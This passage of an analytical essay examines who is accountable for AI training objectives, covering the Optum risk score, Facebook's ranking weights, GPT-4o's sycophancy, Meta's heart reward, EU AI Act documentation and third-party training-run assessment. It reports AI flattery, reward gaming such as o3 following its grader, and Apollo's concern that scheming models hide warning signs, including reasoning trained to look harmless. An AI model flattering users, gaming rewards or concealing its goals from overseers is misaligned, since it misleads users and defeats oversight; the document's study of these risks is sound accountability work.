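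Passi and Barocas report that the staff made these choices based on data, cost and business needs, and never explicitly debated the ethics. The model did barely better than a coin toss for people with scores near 500, and the team couldn't tell whether more data would help without buying it. The company halted the project, so this target never affected a borrower. The researchers saw similar patterns in other projects at the company, but the company may not be typical.

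The case still gives reason to doubt that anyone deliberately chooses a measure. Optum may also have settled on spending without a deliberate choice, since insurers already had the numbers. This is a guess, because nobody outside Optum has described the meetings.

### Responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain

Engineers who use components from other teams or companies can see even less of the whole system. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Many did not think it was their job, or within their power or ability, to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines.

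The researchers' explanation is *modularity*, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how those parts work. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they write that modularity makes large systems manageable but splits up the knowledge a person needs to feel responsible. An engineer who adapts an existing model may not know what biases its training data contained, and the people who trained it may not know how anyone will use it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates the result that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

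*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that the developers it studied wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the main responsibility with their users. They also thought of harm mostly as physical injury. A developer with that view could easily overlook a biased ranking or a flattering answer. The developer who worked on healthcare felt more personally responsible, because some users' well-being depended directly on the system.

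The engineers have a point, because nobody can foresee every use of a component. The excuse is weaker in the chatbot cases, where OpenAI and Meta trained the models, ran the tests and controlled the product. Their problem was that each company's knowledge was split between its teams, and the company could have brought that knowledge together.

Both pieces of fieldwork predate ChatGPT's success. The nearest equivalent for the chatbot cases is journalism, such as the *New York Times* interviews with OpenAI employees. Reporters can reveal a dispute that a company leaves out of its own account. But they hear mostly from people willing to talk, and they can't watch a team make decisions from week to week.

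### Cause, foresight, authority and liability

Arguments about blame often confuse causing an outcome with being able to foresee it or having the authority to prevent it. Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causing a harm and acting faultily. Users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery may have helped cause GPT-4o's sycophancy, but they did nothing wrong and could hardly have foreseen the result. The Model Behavior team reportedly foresaw a problem but didn't have the final say. Zuckerberg had authority over Facebook's ranking, and by the time Anna Stepanov briefed him on reshares, he also had evidence.

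What people can foresee also changes. The designer of the Nerdy reward had little reason to expect goblins in other users' answers. Now that OpenAI has published its findings, anyone who designs a similar reward has good reason to check for side effects. Sycophancy, by contrast, was a known risk by April 2025.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people frequently confuse legal liability with responsibility. Cooper and colleagues say that an accountable party answers for a harm, while a liable party compensates the victims. Under *strict liability*, a company may have to pay even if nobody proves that it was at fault. Conversely, Facebook's leaders can owe the public an explanation for the 2018 point values even though no court has ruled on those values.

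An explanation also needs an audience with some power. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person must explain a decision to a *forum* that can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, a court or a professional body. OpenAI publicly explained the GPT-4o update but named nobody whom a forum could question.

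### Should stakeholders choose the objective?

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that choosing an objective is a political decision. In their view, data scientists should set out the options and the consequences of each, and leave the choice to the stakeholder, who should also keep revisiting it because a system that people act on changes the world it measures. The argument draws on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy, and it covers only systems that help institutions make decisions.

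The hospital risk score is the best case for this position. Obermeyer and colleagues compared three targets, and a health system could have used such a comparison to decide what its programme was for. But nobody is known to have given hospitals one before the researchers published theirs. It is also unclear who "the stakeholder" would have been. The hospital wanted to control costs as well as help the sick, and its patients had no part in the choice.

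Facebook came closer to the procedure. Its staff laid out the trade-off between reducing false content and keeping interaction, and Zuckerberg set the condition for a launch. The position rightly makes him responsible for that decision, but it gives the people who used the feed no say. They could complain or leave, but Facebook didn't answer to elected officials as a government agency does.

Choosing an objective doesn't guarantee achieving it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes an employment service whose managers pick an algorithm to recommend training for job seekers, while caseworkers make the final decisions. Suppose algorithm A would score 10 on the managers' objective if caseworkers followed it exactly, and algorithm B would score 9. If caseworkers' overrides lower A's score to 6 but B's only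 to 8, managers who don't account for the overrides will choose A and get the worse result.

The researchers prove that such cases can arise even when caseworkers are allowed to change only a limited share of the recommendations. They suggest that managers could choose the algorithm that gives the best result when caseworkers make the worst decisions. In the hospital study, doctors could overrule the risk score but barely changed the share of Black patients. Managers therefore can't count on staff to carry out an objective or to correct a bad one.

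### Do technical staff share responsibility?

De Unánue and Sobrino's division of labour works only if technical staff can prepare the options without choosing between values. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give reasons to doubt this. To write an objective as a formula, someone has to decide which goals to leave out and how much weight to give each of the rest. Engineers sometimes pick a loss function simply because it is easy to compute. Whoever defines the available decisions also takes for granted who is in control, without asking whether they should be.

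The cases support this argument. Facebook's engineers decided how much an emoji reaction should count. Meta's researchers decided which weights on hearts to test, so an executive who read their results could compare hearts with helpfulness. But that executive could not have chosen a chatbot that people were less likely to regret using, because nobody had measured regret.

One person's responsibility need not reduce another's, even when many people share it. An engineer who hides a known fault is responsible for hiding it, but that does not make an executive who launches without asking about faults any less responsible. An employee's responsibility also depends on what they knew and did. Stepanov's team at Facebook measured the problem and proposed a change, which is most of what one could ask of people without a veto.

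### Does responsibility follow the power to stop a release?

A third position starts with whoever could have stopped the choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) comes close to this position, proposing that regulators divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses an AI system would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would answer for the risks they shape. The business may not know about those risks, because a supplier may keep them confidential or be unaware of them. Some risks appear only when parts from several suppliers interact.

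Cooper and colleagues make a related case for strict liability. If the law makes those best placed to prevent a harm pay for it, they have a reason to take great care, and victims no longer have to bear the cost as bad luck.

GPT-4o is the clearest example in favour of this position. OpenAI decided at a specific point whether to launch the April version, its testers had given a warning, and refusing would have kept that version from users. Whoever made the decision had more power over the outcome than any rater or engineer, so the position would require OpenAI to identify that person or committee.

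The goblins are a harder case because the people who approved GPT-5.1 had no measurement that would have warned them. But excusing approvers for whatever they didn't know would give them a reason not to ask. The position works only if the people with the power to approve a model also have a reasonable duty to look for problems. OpenAI could have run a sycophancy test in April 2025, but nobody could have listed every odd word that a reward might encourage.

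Some measures aren't under any one group's control. A benchmark designer can't stop other benchmarks from rewarding guesses or decide whether a company releases a model. In the hospital case, the developer, the health systems and the regulators could all have acted, and each could blame the other two.

For a product that one company builds and launches, the best place to start is still with whoever has the power to stop the release, because that person can change the outcome. Technical staff then have a duty to pass on what they know, including what they chose not to measure. De Unánue and Sobrino's demand is harder to meet, since companies would have to give the people affected some say in the objective. No company did that in any of the cases.

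### Whether the users chose it

Companies that train on clicks or ratings can reply that the users did have a say. But users' behaviour doesn't determine a winner until someone decides how to count it. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to 1,000 users each:

| Invented result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 120 | 90 |
| Thumbs down | 60 | 20 |
| Users who came back the next day | 400 | 370 |
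| Users who said they wanted more answers like these | 450 | 600 |

Version A wins on thumbs up and return visits. Version B wins on the survey and on thumbs up minus thumbs down (70 to 60). The company can pick either version and say users preferred it.

Users may also mean something different from what the company counts. Facebook users who pressed "angry" to show dislike of a post helped promote it, though they didn't foresee this and had no authority over the formula. Cooper and colleagues warn that involving users in a system's development can make matters worse for them, because the company can then blame the people it harmed.

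The defence is partly right, because users' reactions are evidence of what they like. Some ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o's warmth when GPT-5 replaced it. A company that dismissed all such reactions as mistakes would be substituting its own taste for theirs. Users also noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of a launch that OpenAI's metrics had supported.

A company could more fairly say that its users chose a behaviour if it told them what their feedback would change and offered them a real alternative. ChatGPT users who selected the Nerdy personality came close to making such a choice, since they asked for a playful style and could switch it off. But they chose it only for their own conversations.

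## What must be disclosed about objectives, and who can check

Most of what outsiders know about these measures came from leaks, research papers and explanations that companies wrote after something went wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires separate technical files for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for *high-risk* systems, which include software used in hiring, education and medical devices. Both files must cover the company's key design choices and what the model or system "is designed to optimise for".

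### What the two files contain

Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation for general-purpose models must contain. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to follow to show that they comply, provides a form based on the annex. In one box, companies describe the stages of training, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, in about 400 words. In another, they explain how and why they made those choices, in about 200.

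The form's sample answer shows how general a description can be. In it, the model first learns to predict the next word with a cross-entropy loss, and the developer then trains it on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to make it more useful. The same description would fit a model trained on doctors' judgements or one trained on hearts. It leaves out whose preferences they were, what instructions those people followed and how much each reward counted.

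Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems, requires more. The *provider*, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must describe how it selected and labelled the data and why its performance metrics suit the system. It must also include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". If a European version of the hospital risk score counted as high-risk, its developer would have to justify its metrics in writing. An investigator could start with the people who signed the test reports, although they may not have chosen the target.

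Annex IV also requires companies to document trade-offs, but only those involved in meeting the Act's own technical requirements. A company could therefore leave out a decision to make a system less helpful to increase engagement.

### Who can read the files

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model gives its Annex XI file on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, or to national authorities. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter document. Its contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks and the origin of its data, but not what the model was optimised for.

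| Document | What it covers | Who can see it | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI file | Design choices and objective of a general-purpose model | Authorities, on request | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Annex XII information | Uses, limits and data of the same model | Companies that build on it | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Training summary | Content used for training | Everyone | Since 2 August 2025 |
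| Annex IV file | Design choices, objective and metrics of a high-risk system | Mainly authorities and official assessors | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to the dates in the last row. The general-purpose duties already apply, and FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for penalties.

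Developers don't have to prepare the Annex XI or XII documents for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and basic technical information. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. Anyone can test an openly released model, but they can't tell from its parameters which rewards were used to train it.

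Margoni and King (2026) describe the principle behind this arrangement as sharing sensitive information confidentially with a small audience and making information needed for public accountability available to everyone. The public part mainly serves people with a legal interest in the training data, such as copyright holders. It doesn't help users who want to know why a chatbot flatters people. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing more of the file but doesn't require it.

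Article 91 lets the Commission demand any information beyond the file that it needs to assess compliance, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer. If the information isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

### What the Annex XI file would have revealed about GPT-4o

The duty didn't yet apply in April 2025, but we can test it by imagining that it did. Under the Code, companies should update the file when they release a new version of a model, if the relevant information has changed. In a conscientious entry for the April update, OpenAI would have said that it had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and why. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it might have decided that the old description still held.

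The file must also include the model's evaluation results. A careful reader might have noticed that none of the evaluations tested for sycophancy, and that omission was the most useful warning they could have found in the file.

But probably nobody outside OpenAI would have read the file in time. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve an update before launch. The Office has to request the file and state a purpose, and it had no obvious reason to do that before users complained. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

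The file would have been more useful afterwards, because companies that follow the Code keep old versions for ten years. An investigator could have compared the March and April entries to check whether the thumbs signal was really new. That matters because the March version was also too agreeable. The form doesn't clearly require companies to state how much weight the signal had, how far the new version led in A/B tests, what testers objected to or who approved the launch. The AI Office would have had to request those details separately and show that it needed them.

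### When another company changes the model

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can change what the model is rewarded for without taking on these duties. The law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act itself doesn't specify when a modifier becomes responsible. The working test is whether the modification uses about a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

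If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, a modifier would have to use about 10²⁵ to count as the provider of a new model. A start-up that used 10²² calculations to train the model on users' heart reactions would fall short by a factor of a thousand, even if the training made the model say goodbye in every conversation. Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor proxy for how much a model's behaviour changes. Even above the threshold, a modifier only has to document the modification under the Code.

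Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known failure modes and provide access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

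A *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses a finished system as intended, doesn't have to write the file. The hospital's duties are less clear if it changes a threshold or retrains the system on its own patients' data. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification. Teichmann (2026) argues that those who design and train a foundation model should carry the upstream duties of transparency and safety. The cases support him on transparency, since a hospital can't disclose a choice of target that nobody told it about.

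### Laws about engagement

The AI Act requires companies to describe an objective but doesn't forbid them to choose engagement. China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, come closer to limiting that choice. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, the measures set emotional boundaries and call for companies to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social interaction. The December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator would have restricted the objective itself by barring providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal.

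A company could comply with a ban on aiming to make users dependent and still cause dependence. Meta's researchers, for example, rewarded hearts without intending to make anyone dependent. A duty to prevent dependence would avoid arguments about intent, but someone would have to measure dependence. Help Net Security points out that current safety benchmarks test for prohibited statements, while this kind of harm builds up over weeks or months of acceptable ones.

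California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users known to be minors must get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators dropped that clause. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, along with regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person.

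These two laws regulate what the operator tells users and how it handles a crisis, but not the reward used to train the chatbot. A company could give hearts any weight in that reward and comply by adding the reminders. Help Net Security cites research in which even a rational user who has been warned about sycophancy can spiral into delusion, so warning users is a weak substitute for improving the reward.

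### What companies say voluntarily

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, are more explicit about engagement than either state law. The Model Spec tells the assistant to help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing with them, and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that its model Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection.

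These are good standards, and critics can hold a company to them. But they describe how the model should behave, and neither document lists the reward signals, their weights or the metrics used to decide whether to launch a model. This omission matters because anyone who had read only the Model Spec in April 2025 would have expected GPT-4o to behave differently.

Companies could publish the missing information, but they have two serious reasons not to. One is secrecy. The Act protects trade secrets even when authorities obtain them, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* shows that this protection extends to source code. But the protection isn't absolute. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a German competition case in which the court asked whether disclosure was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" and weighed the needs of the investigation against confidentiality. Under that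 test, a regulator would have a stronger claim than the public to see a reward's weight. Meta also weakened the secrecy objection by publishing the weights it tested on hearts and the damage they did.

The other reason to keep objectives private is that people can game them. Spammers could write pages to pass a published web filter, and political parties adapted their posts to Facebook's ranking even without seeing the formula. The risk is smaller for a chatbot's reward weights, since outsiders don't write its answers, and larger for the tests used to decide whether to launch a model, because the developer can tune the model to them. A company could reasonably publish which signals it uses and roughly how much each one counts, but keep the test questions private and let an outside assessor hold a second set.

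### Assessing the training run

That assessor would learn more by seeing how the developer trained the model. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* proposed that outsiders examine what happens during post-training, including the reward signals and how the developer responds to warning signs. Apollo is concerned about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Apollo argues that a model might show signs of scheming partway through training and hide them by the end. It says it is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

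The same access would help with more ordinary faults:

| Type of assessment | What the assessor examines | Earlier case where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Versions of the model saved during training | o3's growing tendency to follow its grader |
| Data inspection | Example answers, reward models and the model's own rollouts | The Nerdy reward that favoured goblins |
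| Process review | A log of what the developer noticed and what it did in response | The changes that together weakened GPT-4o's primary reward |

Process reviews address a problem that the other two would miss. Suppose a developer sees worrying statements in a model's written reasoning and trains it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, and the reasoning is no longer good evidence of what the model will do. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the developer's own alarm. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

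Apollo distinguishes trade secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a sentence. An assessor can study bulk training data on the developer's computers, with limits on what leaves them. Those limits can't stop an assessor from remembering a short design secret, such as a reward weight, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints, so that a leak would do less damage.

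Apollo is optimistic about cost because assessors could work during training without delaying a launch. But it gives no price, and thorough tests can be expensive. Højmark and colleagues needed 144 fine-tuned copies of o3 to measure one tendency.

Apollo also has a stake in the proposal, since it intends to carry out such assessments. By early September 2026, the list of work on Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* included many tests of finished or nearly finished models but no completed training-run assessment. The reward-seeking study with OpenAI came close, because it used checkpoints from an old run. The assessor's power is also limited, since Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic released the model anyway. Apollo's 2024 tests of GPT-4o looked for scheming and self-awareness, so they wouldn't have warned anyone about flattery.

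### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research acknowledges that outside evaluators get access before a launch because companies volunteer it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessment "where appropriate" and leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. A company can therefore invite outsiders to assess biological weapons risks without ever letting them examine its engagement metrics.

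In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to accepting third-party evaluators embedded in its laboratory. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone embedded at OpenAI in April 2025 might have read the Slack channel about sycophancy and asked why the launch was going ahead, a question that no disclosure form would have prompted.

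Everyday contact also makes capture more likely. An evaluator who works beside a team may come to share its assumptions, and one who depends on the company for access has a reason not to embarrass it. So the terms of access matter more than where the evaluators work. They would need to see rewards and A/B results as well as the finished model, to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and to keep their access after an unwelcome report. Even then they could only warn, unless the company or the law also gave them the power to delay a launch.

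### Asking the public

Evaluators can check whether a company met its objective, but they don't give the people affected a say in choosing it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to give them one in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. About 1,000 US adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, to propose rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

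Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. It then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and maths, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. These results go against the common fear that public input makes a model worse.

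The participants had a say only in the principles. Anthropic's staff merged similar statements, reworded them for training and decided how to turn them into rewards. Nobody asked the participants how much helpfulness they would give up for a friendlier tone, or which results should block a launch.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say at each of these points, including the choice of reward functions and metrics. They accept that most people aren't experts in machine learning, so participants would need time to deliberate or organisations to represent them. Their paper is a theoretical framework and doesn't test any procedure.

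Meta's heart experiment suggests a question that might work. A company could show a random sample of users the results for weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, including the lost helpfulness and the extra goodbyes, and ask which version they would want. Suppose 40% choose 0, 35% choose 0.1 and 25% choose 0.3. If the option with the most votes wins, the weight is 0. But if people prefer weights closer to their first choice, 0.1 would win a head-to-head vote against either alternative, with 60% preferring it to 0 and 75% preferring it to 0.3.

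Whoever picks the counting rule therefore picks the weight. Bachmann and colleagues want such questions decided democratically too, for instance by a council of citizens with expert advisers, because otherwise a company could consult the public and still decide the result itself.
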